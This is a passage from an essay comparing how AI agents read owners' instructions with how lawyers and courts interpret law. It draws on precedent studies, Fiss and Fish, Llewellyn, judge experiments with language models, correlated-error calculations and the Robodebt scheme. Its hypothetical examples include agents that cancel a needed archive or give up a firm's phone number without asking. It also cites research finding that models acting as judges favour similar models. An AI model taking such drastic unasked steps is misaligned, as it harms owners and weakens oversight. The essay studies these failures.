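Some researchers have tried to collect cases without waiting for disputes. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) began with 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum. They showed these to 20 legal experts in six online workshops, along with five types of answer, ranging from a content warning to specific advice. The experts named the facts that would change which type of answer was appropriate. For a mobile game company's question about legal strategy, these facts included whether children play the games and whether the advertisers collect data.

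GPT-4 then wrote new versions of a question by varying one such fact. In one version of the games question, the advertisers collected no data. In another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. Finally, members of the public rated the answers and repaired any faulty cases.

This design at least partly avoids both weaknesses above. A repository can include easy cases as well as close calls, and a rater who sees several versions of a question is less likely to fix on one vivid story. The repository also exists outside any particular model, so it can outlast one. But Feng and colleagues described a process with early examples and did not test whether a model that used the repository would behave better. Caputo, who has since worked with the team, adds that the experts choose in advance which facts matter. Nobody can fully predict how a model will extend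 the existing cases to a new case.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions help with two tasks: deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities, and rating the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale. Thirty-five Reddit users and 60 paid participants took part, and the researchers also ran a version with language models. In one condition, the decision-maker used written rules. In the other, a program retrieved the 15 most similar past decisions, the decision-maker marked which ones applied, and the marked decisions determined the outcome.

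In four of the five groups, both people and models matched the group's actual judgments more often with past decisions than with written rules. The improvement was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for models. The exception was the forum AmItheAsshole, where neither people nor models improved significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of doubtful posts may explain this.

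Chen and Zhang also asked the human participants for a free decision after reviewing the cases. In the four successful groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made with the rules. So it seems to have mattered that the precedents were binding, though the fifth group showed the opposite pattern. Encouragingly for agents, a record of decisions can convey a group's standards better than its written rules do. But Chen and Zhang treated the recorded decisions as correct, and an agent's memory will contain some mistakes.

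### When the recorded decision is wrong

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They wrote refund and claim requests under paraphrases of nine real policies and selected 65 that were close calls for the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model saw the policy, a request and three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few facts changed. The researchers varied the facts of the past cases and the decisions recorded for them. The table shows how often the model approved the new request. With no past cases, it approved 55.1% of the time.

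| Decision recorded for the past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 points on average, although the request and the policy stayed the same. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were recorded, the model approved the new request 26.2 points less often after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial, possibly because the request looked weaker next to the deserving cases.

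A lawyer might call that distinguishing, and sometimes distinguishing would be right. But the drop was about as large for requests that human annotators thought the model should approve (24.6 points) as for those they thought it should deny (23.3 points), so the drop was not just a correction.

In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. He had played for three hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours, leaving refunds beyond that to discretion. The three past cases were a purchase of in-game currency, an account banned from the game, and a game played for 120 hours. With no past cases, the model approved the request in one of six tries. It approved none when the past cases were recorded as denied and all six when they were recorded as approved. A careful judge would have distinguished the denials, since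 each depended on a fact missing from this request, and would have doubted the approvals, two of which violated express terms of the policy.

Changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9.0 points when the past cases were near-copies of somebody else's request, compared with 42.7 points in the same run when they were near-copies of the request itself. The recorded decisions had less effect on a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna (32.7 points), than on DeepSeek. Part of that difference may be because the requests were chosen as close calls for DeepSeek. Still, an owner's saved notes may not have the same effect on a new model.

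Yao and colleagues also tried a rough equivalent of overruling. Using invented policies, they reversed a random quarter of the stored decisions, which moved new decisions 18.3 points toward the errors. Reversing the cases that the search was most likely to find moved them 40.2 points. They then had a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing it. Measured the same way, this removed most of the shift. On the measure they had planned beforehand, it missed their target of a 70% cut because the checking model made its own mistakes.

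### Correcting every copy at once

If a developer finds that its agents misread "unused", it can change the guidance or the model and can give every copy the new reading the same day. No court can do this, because a ruling helps only the contractors who hear about it. Caputo notes that when developers train models on written principles, a change in the principles can spread through the system quickly. Developers who depend on human annotators must first teach them the new policy and collect new judgments.

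Buyl and colleagues warn that a choice made in training can repeat itself across millions of conversations as soon as the model is in use, whereas precedent develops gradually, which leaves time for review and correction. Suppose the developer responds to the lost archive by telling every agent that a service holding files counts as used. The next customer has forty abandoned trial accounts, and her agent keeps paying for all of them because each contains a welcome document that the vendor put there. A court would have distinguished her case from the first when it came up, but the developer has already applied the rule to everyone.

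The objection holds against a developer that sends out a correction untested, but it doesn't show that fast correction is a mistake, because the developer can test first. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to invent situations in which someone obeys the first version of a policy but breaks the second. A developer could use the same method to compare the old and new meanings of "unused" and might find the welcome documents in an afternoon.

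A model that invents cases may not generate the ones it would misread. In court, litigants have money at stake, so they bring up facts that no judge thought of. To find more of these unforeseen cases, the developer could first give the new reading to a small share of its agents, leave the old one in place elsewhere, and compare how often owners reverse cancellations in each group. The comparison would work only if owners notice what their agents have cancelled.

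## Shared professional culture

A record of past decisions helps only if its readers interpret it in roughly the same way. Lawyers often do, even where neither the words of a statute nor an earlier case settles the question. The fourth premise of the objection is that they agree because they share a professional culture, which an AI agent lacks. This lack is less obvious than an agent's lack of money or a court, because a large language model has been trained on more law than any lawyer has read, along with an enormous number of instructions between ordinary people.

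### Fiss: rules that discipline the judge

In the early 1980s some American scholars doubted that anything constrains a reader. For years Sanford Levinson had built his constitutional law course around the question of whether the court got it right. By 1982 he was losing faith in the question because he had come to think that readers create meaning rather than discover it. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, took the opposite view that year in "Objectivity and Interpretation".

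Mautner (2007), in *Colloquium on Owen Fiss' "Objectivity and Interpretation" and "Judging as a Practice"*, explains Fiss's two main ideas. Disciplining rules are the professional norms that determine what is relevant to a judge's decision and how much weight it deserves. An interpretive community is the group that accepts those norms as binding. Under these rules, a judge deciding whether a burst water main is a "flood" under an insurance policy may consider the policy's other exclusions, but not the fact that she banks with the insurer. Because the norms belong to the profession, a judge who follows them is not just imposing her own taste.

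Fiss accepted that such a judge, though constrained by the profession, can still be wrong. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) it rejected segregation in schools. Fiss thought both decisions might be objective in his sense, though only *Brown* was correct.

### Fish: rules need readers too

Stanley Fish, a literary scholar who also taught law, replied in "Fish v. Fiss" (1984) that a rule is itself a text, so someone has to interpret it before it can constrain anyone. He imagined a basketball coach whose player can dribble and shoot but has never been in a game. The coach tells him to take only good shots, which he defines as shots taken close to the basket with nobody in the way. In the last seconds, with the team a point behind, the player gets the ball in a crowd of defenders and holds it until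 the buzzer, then explains that he didn't have a good shot.

A developer could easily have the same experience. Suppose she tells an agent to ask before taking drastic steps, and defines a drastic step as one that deletes data. The agent then gives up the firm's old phone number without asking. This deletes no data, but customers can no longer call. She can add phone numbers to the definition, but an experienced office manager would not have needed the definition.

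Fish (2022), in *The Theory Debates of the 1980s*, restates the argument using Fiss's examples of disciplining rules, such as staying independent of the parties' interests and listening to grievances one would rather not hear. Fish cannot imagine a judge who needs reminding of these rules, because someone who ignored them would no longer be acting as a judge. He argues that training has already shaped what a lawyer notices, so she never comes to a text wondering what to do.

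Fiss accepted that professionals absorb many norms so thoroughly that they apply them almost by instinct, but he insisted that judges sometimes stop and weigh the norms consciously. Mautner thinks Fish neglects this conscious weighing. Fish answers that judges do reflect on norms, but inside the practice and with its materials.

If Fiss is right, AI developers can write down much of what constrains a competent reader, but if Fish is right, those written rules work only for an agent that has already learned the rest. Fish's basketball example proves less against rules than he wanted, because a player who knew the game would still benefit from hearing that this coach dislikes long shots.

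Mautner thinks Fiss leaves a harder problem unsolved. Some Orthodox Jews in Israel gave a television interview and then learned that the channel would broadcast it on the Sabbath. Their rabbi told them this would put them in breach of religious law, so they asked a court to stop the broadcast. One judge could in good faith put freedom of speech first and another freedom of religion, and both would be following the norms of Israeli law. A legal culture can support opposite answers, so belonging to it narrows a judge's choices without always settling them.

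### Llewellyn's steadying factors

In the 1930s Karl Llewellyn was a leading legal realist, one of the American scholars who doubted that formal rules decide cases. By the 1950s many American lawyers feared that appeals had become unpredictable, and in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he set out to show from legal practice that they hadn't.

*Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors* (Covell, 2000) covers the fourteen features of appeal courts that Llewellyn thought made their decisions fairly predictable. Some concern what judges have learned, and others how a court organises its work. The table compares nine of them with the position of an AI agent reading an instruction.

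| Steadying factor | In an appeal court | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Law-conditioned officials | Judges are trained lawyers and see problems as lawyers do | Training on legal and everyday text, but no career in the principal's trade |
| Known doctrinal techniques | Judges handle precedents and statutes in accepted ways | Can apply a canon on request, but its default habits vary |
| Opinion of the court | Judges publish their reasons | Gives reasons if asked, though they may not be what produced the act |
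| Frozen record | No new facts on appeal | Can go and look for more facts |
| Issues sharpened in advance | Lawyers have already narrowed the question | Has to notice that there is a question |
| Adversary argument | Each side's lawyer attacks the other's reading | None, unless somebody adds a critic |
| Group decision | Several judges temper each other's extremes | Usually one model working alone |
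| Known bench | Lawyers learn how particular judges think | The principal can learn its habits until the model changes |
| Professional judicial office | The role presses judges to be impartial | Works for one side, and should |

The lack of a clearly defined issue is harder to spot than the missing group or the missing opponent, but it may do more damage. By the time an appeal court hears the case about the subscriptions, two lawyers have spent months establishing that it depends on the meaning of one word. The agent in the example had a list of log-in dates and never noticed that "use" could have two meanings. A second model could help if its job is to review the agent's reasoning for words that could mean something else.

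The agent has one advantage over an appeal court, which has to work with the facts in the record. The agent could have looked inside the document store.

Llewellyn did not think these factors made the outcomes of appeals certain. He qualified several of them, conceding for example that legal doctrine usually allows more than one outcome and that the accepted techniques leave wide room for choice. He gave the most weight to what he called the period style, the general way lawyers of a given time work. In the Formal Style, the rules decide the case and policy is for the legislature. In the Grand Style, which he preferred, a court tests a precedent against the reputation of the judge who wrote it, the broader principle behind it, and the likely consequences of following it. He argued that the Grand Style makes decisions more predictable, because very different judges will reach the same result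 from a rule that makes sense on its face.

### Situation sense and its critics

Llewellyn called the skill behind the Grand Style *situation sense*. A judge who has it recognises the type of problem in front of her and sees a sound answer to that type. Rohan (1963), in *The Common Law Tradition*, an early critical study of Llewellyn's book, explains that the judge must put aside the "fireside equities", the details that pull at the emotions but have no bearing on the type of problem. One such detail is that the plaintiff is a widow and the defendant a railroad.

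Rohan complains that Llewellyn gave no method for telling these details from the ones that count. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a case about a car with a defective wheel, one judge pointed out that Buick had bought eighty thousand wheels from the same maker and found no defective wood in any of them. Llewellyn treated this as a fireside equity in Buick's favour. Rohan thought evidence about a company's supplier and safety record could hardly be irrelevant. A judge can sort the facts if she already understands the problem clearly, but sorting them was supposed to help her understand it.

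Rohan also noticed that most of Llewellyn's examples came from commercial law, which Llewellyn knew best, and that Llewellyn often credited the good result to one judge's special knowledge. In a case about a loan, he credited Judge Lehman's understanding of property and business finance. Legal training alone may therefore not supply the sense of a situation. An agent cancelling software for a dental practice needs to know that dentists have to keep old X-rays, and it could understand the canons well and still miss this.

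### Judges, lawyers, students and the public

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether legal training produces the agreement Llewellyn described. They gave two problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one, a law banned leaving junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and somebody had left reusable water containers in the desert. Some participants read that construction workers had left them, and others that a group helping immigrants had. In the other problem, a police officer had passed confidential information about an investigation to a family planning centre, which was pro-life in one version and pro-choice in the other. Participants had to decide whether the officer must have known that the disclosure was illegal to have broken the law.

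Dictionaries and grammar could not settle these problems. The public split almost evenly on whether the police officer and the construction workers had broken the law, but 65% found a violation when the containers belonged to the immigrant aid group. Clear majorities of both judges and lawyers found that the officer had broken the law and that the containers were not litter, whoever had left them. Students agreed with one another more than the public did, but less than the judges and lawyers.

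The researchers had also asked four questions about values, such as whether the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights. The public's readings followed their values, and the students' did so a little less, but the judges' and lawyers' readings did not. On climate change and legalising marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided along the same cultural lines as everybody else, so they resisted the influence of their values only when they were doing legal work.

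The lawyers did as well as the judges, even though they have no judicial office and no protection from angry litigants, so those parts of Llewellyn's list cannot explain the result. Training and experience probably explain it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train an AI system to read the same way. However, the evidence covers only two problems, and many of the judges were volunteers from judicial conferences.

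Agreement among lawyers is also not evidence of what a layperson meant. A small business owner belongs to the lay group, which split about evenly. If she wrote her own rule against leaving junk in the yard, judges could all agree on its meaning and still be wrong about what she meant.

Readers also tend to overlook this kind of gap. In a 2008 study of contract interpretation, Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson found that people overestimate how many others share their reading. An agent with the same tendency would treat the owner's words as plain and not ask her what she meant.

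Even professional writers may not know the conventions their readers use. In 2013 Gluck and Bressman reported a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft federal statutes. Many did not know, or did not use, canons that courts routinely apply to their work. The agency officials in Walker's survey knew the linguistic canons much better, but they mostly write rules under statutes that others drafted. A canon can help a writer convey meaning to a reader only if both know it. The owner has never heard of the rule of the last antecedent, so an agent that applies it will infer something from her word order that she did not mean to convey by it.

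### Posner and Saran: a formalist judge

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) tested how language models behave in a judge's position by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment used a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, which gave four versions of the appeal.

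Sympathy swayed the federal judges much more than precedent did. OpenAI's GPT-4o and law students who had taken the same test were swayed much more by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

A later experiment tested choice of law, which determines which state's or country's law governs a cross-border dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes.

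Posner and Saran argue that the ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome is a strength, and they do not conclude that the models are better judges. They also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge because it decided as students do, and few people think students make better judges than judges do. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) singles out this second argument with some amusement.

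That argument skips a step, because students could be worse judges overall and still be right to ignore a defendant's attractive personal history. Llewellyn would probably have called such history a fireside equity and told the judges to ignore it too. Students also don't always resist irrelevant facts better than professionals do, and in Kahan and colleagues' experiment they did worse. The war-crimes test shows that GPT-4o could put sympathy aside, but not whether it had situation sense. Testing for that would require a case in which an unmentioned fact changes the type of problem.

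Both experiments also supplied the governing law. An owner's message comes with none, and models seem less formalist when they have to decide for themselves how to interpret a text. In the experiment by He and colleagues, all five models on average preferred a rule's purpose to its narrow wording when they weren't told which to follow. "AI is a formalist" therefore fairly describes how two OpenAI models applied legal rules, but it doesn't reliably predict how an agent will read "unused" in an owner's message.

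### Do the readings hold still?

A reader who belongs to a culture should give much the same answer from one day to the next. Harvard Law School describes an experiment in which Carissa Chen put 100 questions from past disputes over ordinary meaning to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The same product could answer the same question differently a few months later. Answers also shifted when Chen added irrelevant remarks. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world affected whether it called a tomato a vegetable.

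In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama and colleagues similarly found that changing the format of a question about legal meaning could reverse a model's answer. The models' judgments also agreed only weakly to moderately with people's.

An agent reads a lot of irrelevant text as it works. Before it decides which subscriptions are unused, it may have read forty emails, a newsletter and a vendor's renewal notice. If a sentence about the colour red can change an interpretation, so might any of these.

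People's answers can also change. Chen argued that a person asked about the tomato would give the same answer in six months, which is plausible for tomatoes. But in Kahan and colleagues' study, members of the public judged some water containers differently depending on who had left them. Trained readers, who are the fair comparison, did not. Both sets of model tests used systems that are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well be more consistent. A developer would need to rerun the tests on the model it sells.

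This instability could help an agent decide whether to ask for clarification, where its worst problem is that it may be confident and wrong. It could test several wordings of the instruction, with and without the surrounding emails, and treat a change of answer as a sign of doubt. Chen suggests a similar use for courts, in which agreement across models, prompts and conditions may mark the cases where ordinary readers would agree. An unchanged answer is a less reliable sign that the reading is right, since models can share a mistake and repeat it consistently.

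### Everyday language as a culture

Some judges think models have already absorbed the relevant culture, that of ordinary speakers. In 2024, federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom had a case about whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not settle the question, so he asked ChatGPT. He later argued that models could help determine ordinary meaning because they learn from so much everyday text. His former clerk Alana Frederick adds that a machine built to predict language is well suited to predicting how people understand it.

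*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) discusses the stock example of a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". Researchers had asked 2,800 English speakers whether things such as buses, bicycles and ambulances are vehicles, and methods based on language models produced answers that correlated significantly with the speakers' answers. For an agent that reads a layperson's messages, matching ordinary usage is a more relevant skill than knowing how appeal judges think.

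Pruss and Allen object that such answers still leave the reader with discretion. In 2022 a Florida judge struck down a requirement to wear masks on public transport, partly by choosing the dictionary sense of "sanitation" that meant cleaning over the one that meant keeping things clean. Only the second sense would have covered masks. Two later studies of the word reached the opposite conclusion. A judge who consults a model still has to choose the question, the wording and the context, and each choice can favour one side.

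Their concern is mainly political, since they deny that a poll of ordinary usage, real or simulated, gives a court democratic authority to say what the law is. That concern doesn't apply to an agent cancelling software, which only needs a good idea of what the owner wants. Their point about discretion does apply, because the agent chooses which question to ask. "Do people use a service they never log in to?" and "Do people use a safe they never open?" are likely to get different answers, and an agent that asks itself only the first will find support for its 90-day test.

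### Ranking principles that conflict

Much of a profession's culture concerns what to do when two good principles conflict. In the annotator study discussed in connection with precedent, Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. An answer could aim to be accurate, to send the user to a doctor, or to reduce anxiety. Telling the user that they may have a brain tumour serves accuracy at the expense of reducing anxiety. Annotators who accept all three principles but rank them differently will prefer different answers.

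Buyl and colleagues call this room for choice *alignment discretion*. Before training a language model, a developer may train a reward model, which learns from the annotators' choices to score new answers. In the study, reward models could closely copy the annotators' ranking of principles, but the ranking did not reliably carry over to language models trained with such scores. Three widely used models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also differed significantly from the human choices.

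Training on written principles has not always shown a model how to weigh them against each other. According to Anthropic's 2023 account of its method, the model used one principle at a time when it criticised an answer or compared two answers, so it saw every principle many times but not all of them together. A judge in Mautner's Sabbath case has to consider speech and religion together and tell the losing side why it lost. A model trained on one principle at a time has to learn their relative weight from somewhere else, and the developer may not know where.

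A model is not always wrong to depart from its annotators, since their choices were often arbitrary. But members of a profession would normally notice if newcomers ranked its principles differently from their teachers, and would argue about it. In training, nobody notices the difference unless a researcher measures it.

### Vocabulary without criticism

The case that models already have a professional culture is stronger now than when Llewellyn's kind of judgment seemed to need a lifetime on the bench. Fish's account supports it. If readers are constrained by habits they have absorbed rather than by rules they consult, then a system made almost entirely of absorbed habits looks like a good candidate for the same kind of constraint. Posner himself says that models are remarkably good at spotting patterns across recurring sets of facts, which is a large part of what Llewellyn admired.

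Posner sees one obstacle to replacing human judges with AI in the fact that models learn the "official story" of law. Judicial opinions give the formal reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the judge. A model trained on them may write a perfect opinion without having learned when an experienced judge would find the result absurd and look for a way around it. Written office rules probably leave out similar knowledge, such as that the rule about approving purchases does not cover pens.

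To explain how experts acquire such knowledge, Kahan and colleagues draw on Howard Margolis, who studied why experts and the public disagree about risk. He held that expert judgment depends on recognising patterns quickly, as when a strong chess player sees at once that a position is promising. This recognition becomes reliable because experts repeatedly review their successes and failures. A young lawyer, for example, learns how much weight a canon carries partly by relying on it before a judge who isn't persuaded.

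Models receive a great deal of correction in training, so they have more than words to learn from. But the correction comes from, for example, an annotator choosing the better of two answers or a test checking whether code runs. The model can't learn from either that the person who wrote "clean up the shared drive" meant the duplicate photos and was upset to lose the drafts. Developers could collect that kind of correction by asking principals, some time after a task, whether the agent had understood them, and by recording their reasons along with their answers.

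Colleagues, opponents and higher courts also test a lawyer's reading, and the lawyer can argue back. Some of this is easy to imitate. For instance, a model from a different developer could criticize the agent's reading before the agent acts. A critic who knows the firm is harder to imitate. If a new bookkeeper proposed the 90-day test at a staff meeting, whoever had last needed a document from the archive would bring it up. The agent could get the same help by sending its list of planned cancellations to the people who use the services, as well as to the owner who pays for them.

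## Speed, scale and repeated error

A bookkeeper with a bad test for deciding which subscriptions are unused applies it at one firm, perhaps once a year. If a developer's agents adopt the same test, they can apply it at thousands of firms before the first owner notices a missing file. Courts take a long time to correct a mistaken reading, but people can usually tolerate the delay because one human reader does limited damage in the meantime. The damage from AI agents may not be so limited, because they read fast and many copies run at once.

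### Exposure

A simple way to measure the damage is *exposure*, the number of wrong acts per day multiplied by the number of days until someone corrects the reading behind them:

E = n × m × d

- n is the number of instructions the agents carry out each day.
- m is the share they misread.
- d is the number of days from the first wrong act to the correction.

Suppose a developer's agents carry out 10 million instructions a day and misread one in 10,000. That error rate is low, but it produces 1,000 wrong acts a day. The total reaches 2,000 if the developer corrects the reading in two days, and 300,000 if the correction takes 300 days.

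It is not unusual for a court case to take 300 days. The table applies the same rate of 1,000 wrong acts a day to official figures on how long cases take. The American figures cover the year to June 2026 and come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The figure for England and Wales covers April to June 2026 and comes from Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court*. The Australian figure covers 2023–24 and comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

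| Time until correction | Days | Wrong acts at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fix by the developer (assumed) | 2 | 2,000 |
| Australian tribunal, welfare agency cases (median 16 weeks) | 112 | 112,000 |
| US federal civil case, filing to conclusion (median 6.9 months) | 210 | 210,000 |
| English or Welsh small claim, start to trial (median 41 weeks) | 287 | 287,000 |
| US federal civil case, filing to trial (median 33.7 months) | about 1,026 | about 1.03 million |

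These times start when somebody files a case, which may be months after the harm, and an appeal adds more time. But a developer doesn't need a court's permission to fix its software. The longer times matter if the developer doesn't know about the misreading or disputes it.

The same delay does little harm when the reader is one contractor. If he applies a mistaken reading once a month, he commits about ten wrong acts in 300 days, and a court can deal with those.

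Exposure also counts every wrong act equally, whether it ends a $4 trial or destroys an archive. If one wrong act in 100 destroys something irreplaceable, correcting the error after two days leaves 20 such losses, and correcting it after 300 days leaves 3,000.

### Correlated error

The average number of mistakes is a poor guide to how many can happen at once. Suppose 1,000 readers each have a 10% chance of misreading an instruction. If they err independently, about 100 of them will get it wrong, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If they all share one reading, the average is still 100, but there is a 90% chance that nobody errs and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

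This is *correlated error*, the same mistake made by many agents at once because they share a model or training. Most real cases fall between the two extremes. For N readers who each err with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of errors, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√( N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ] )

where ρ is the correlation between any two readers' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together.

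| Correlation between readers (ρ) | Standard deviation around the average of 100 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 95 |
| 1 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between any two readers, makes the spread ten times as wide. A support team that can handle 100 complaints may be overwhelmed by several hundred about the same thing.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a developer that tests 1,000 copies on the same message may learn little more than it would from testing one. The copies don't always err together, because each works with different emails and files, and even irrelevant text can change an answer.

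Correlated errors also make it less useful to have several models check each other. If five models each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five always reach the same reading, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single model.

Using models from different companies gives limited protection against repeated error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing independently and at random among three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly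 correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. An agent therefore shouldn't treat agreement from a second company's model as independent confirmation, though that model's review is still worth having.

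Both studies used models that are old by late 2026, and they measured mistakes on questions with known answers. Models might share more or fewer mistakes about what an owner means by "use". The trend in the studies still gives reason to doubt that better models alone will solve the problem, since a group of models can make fewer mistakes overall while sharing more of those that remain.

Human readers share mistakes too. Contractors learn from the same trade manuals, and government agency staff follow the same handbook. But people usually apply a mistaken handbook slowly, and some notice that it is producing absurd results.

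### Citron: when software changes a rule

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how automation removes this protection. American government agencies had begun to let software decide who received benefits. Programmers translating laws and policies into code sometimes changed the rules. In Colorado, they put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law.

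When software code misstates a rule, the mistake affects everyone in the state to whom the rule applies, rather than just the people one caseworker deals with. Citron argued that such a mistake in effect makes a new rule without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. Individual hearings are a poor way to correct it, because a hearing decides one person's case and may leave the code unchanged. Officials also tend to trust a computer's output.

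Citron wanted agencies to test their systems and keep audit trails showing which rules the software had applied to each person. She also wanted people to make the decisions that call for discretion.

With a language model, nobody has to translate "cancel the subscriptions we no longer use" into code, and an agent can consider facts that no programmer listed in advance. But a tendency to misread instructions is harder to find in a model's weights than a wrong rule is in code. Colorado's programmers could correct a wrong rule once they knew about it, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model or add guidance, then check that the model now interprets instructions differently.

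### Robodebt

The mechanism Citron described later operated on a much larger scale in Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme. Robodebt was rule-based automation, not an AI agent. Officials had chosen how to interpret the law, and the software only did the arithmetic.

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depended on her actual income in each fortnight. The tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt compared those figures with what people had declared and prompted them online to explain any difference. If they didn't reply, didn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

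Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$13,000 in all. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half, and correctly claims benefits for that period. If her employer's record covers the full year, averaging assigns A$500 to every fortnight. She appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits, and the software may calculate a debt.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces its overview. Before Robodebt, officials compared the same two sets of records, but a mismatch only prompted a closer review, in about 20,000 cases a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based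 on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, put the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000, a higher figure because many had not repaid anything.

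### Why tribunal decisions did not stop it

People knew about the problem almost from the start, as the table shows.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the Act | Sent Cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 | A national welfare body wrote to the minister about wrong debts | Defended the scheme |
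| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled averaging unlawful | Did not appeal, and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice against averaging | Left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Settled a court case and ended the practice in November |

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, made the March 2017 ruling and four more like it that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister put the number at 424. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, but the Commission found that those decisions did not consider the relevant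 legal provisions.

Each ruling settled one person's debt. The department complied and continued to average everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal heard first-level appeals in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal to the next level would have made the argument public, but the department didn't appeal. Most recipients therefore could not know that people with the same problem were winning.

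The announcement that ended the practice came 986 days after Carney's first ruling on 8 March 2017. A faster tribunal would have made little difference. By 2023–24 the tribunal was deciding half of the welfare agency's cases within 16 weeks, but a quick ruling reduces exposure only if it changes what the software does next. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later recalled the Commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions and raising the important ones with senior officials.

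Robodebt is an imperfect example of misreading the law. Before the scheme began, lawyers had pointed out that it conflicted with the Act, and the Commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. By 2018 at the latest, officials' refusal to act on what they had been told about the law was a bigger problem than their misunderstanding of it.

The case also counts against part of the objection. Australia had courts, a tribunal, trained lawyers and a statute that required officials to have regard to tribunal decisions, yet a bad reading still lasted for years. An AI developer that monitored complaints and wanted to fix mistakes could do much better without any of those institutions. But the government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion, and a developer may also be slow to question a reading that appears to save its customers money.

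The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government let independent experts examine the rules behind automated decisions and consider a body to audit those decisions, and that the tribunal publish significant welfare rulings. Progress has been slow. In 2024 the Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that none had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from tribunal decisions. In October that year the social services department said it would review another group of debts under its own interpretation of the law, despite a tribunal ruling that cast doubt on its method. In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for a law on automated government decisions.

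### Treating like cases alike

Defenders of automation can reply that uniform readings are fairer, because two people with the same facts should get the same answer whichever official handles the case. A single reading also makes results predictable, which is partly why lawyers value precedent.

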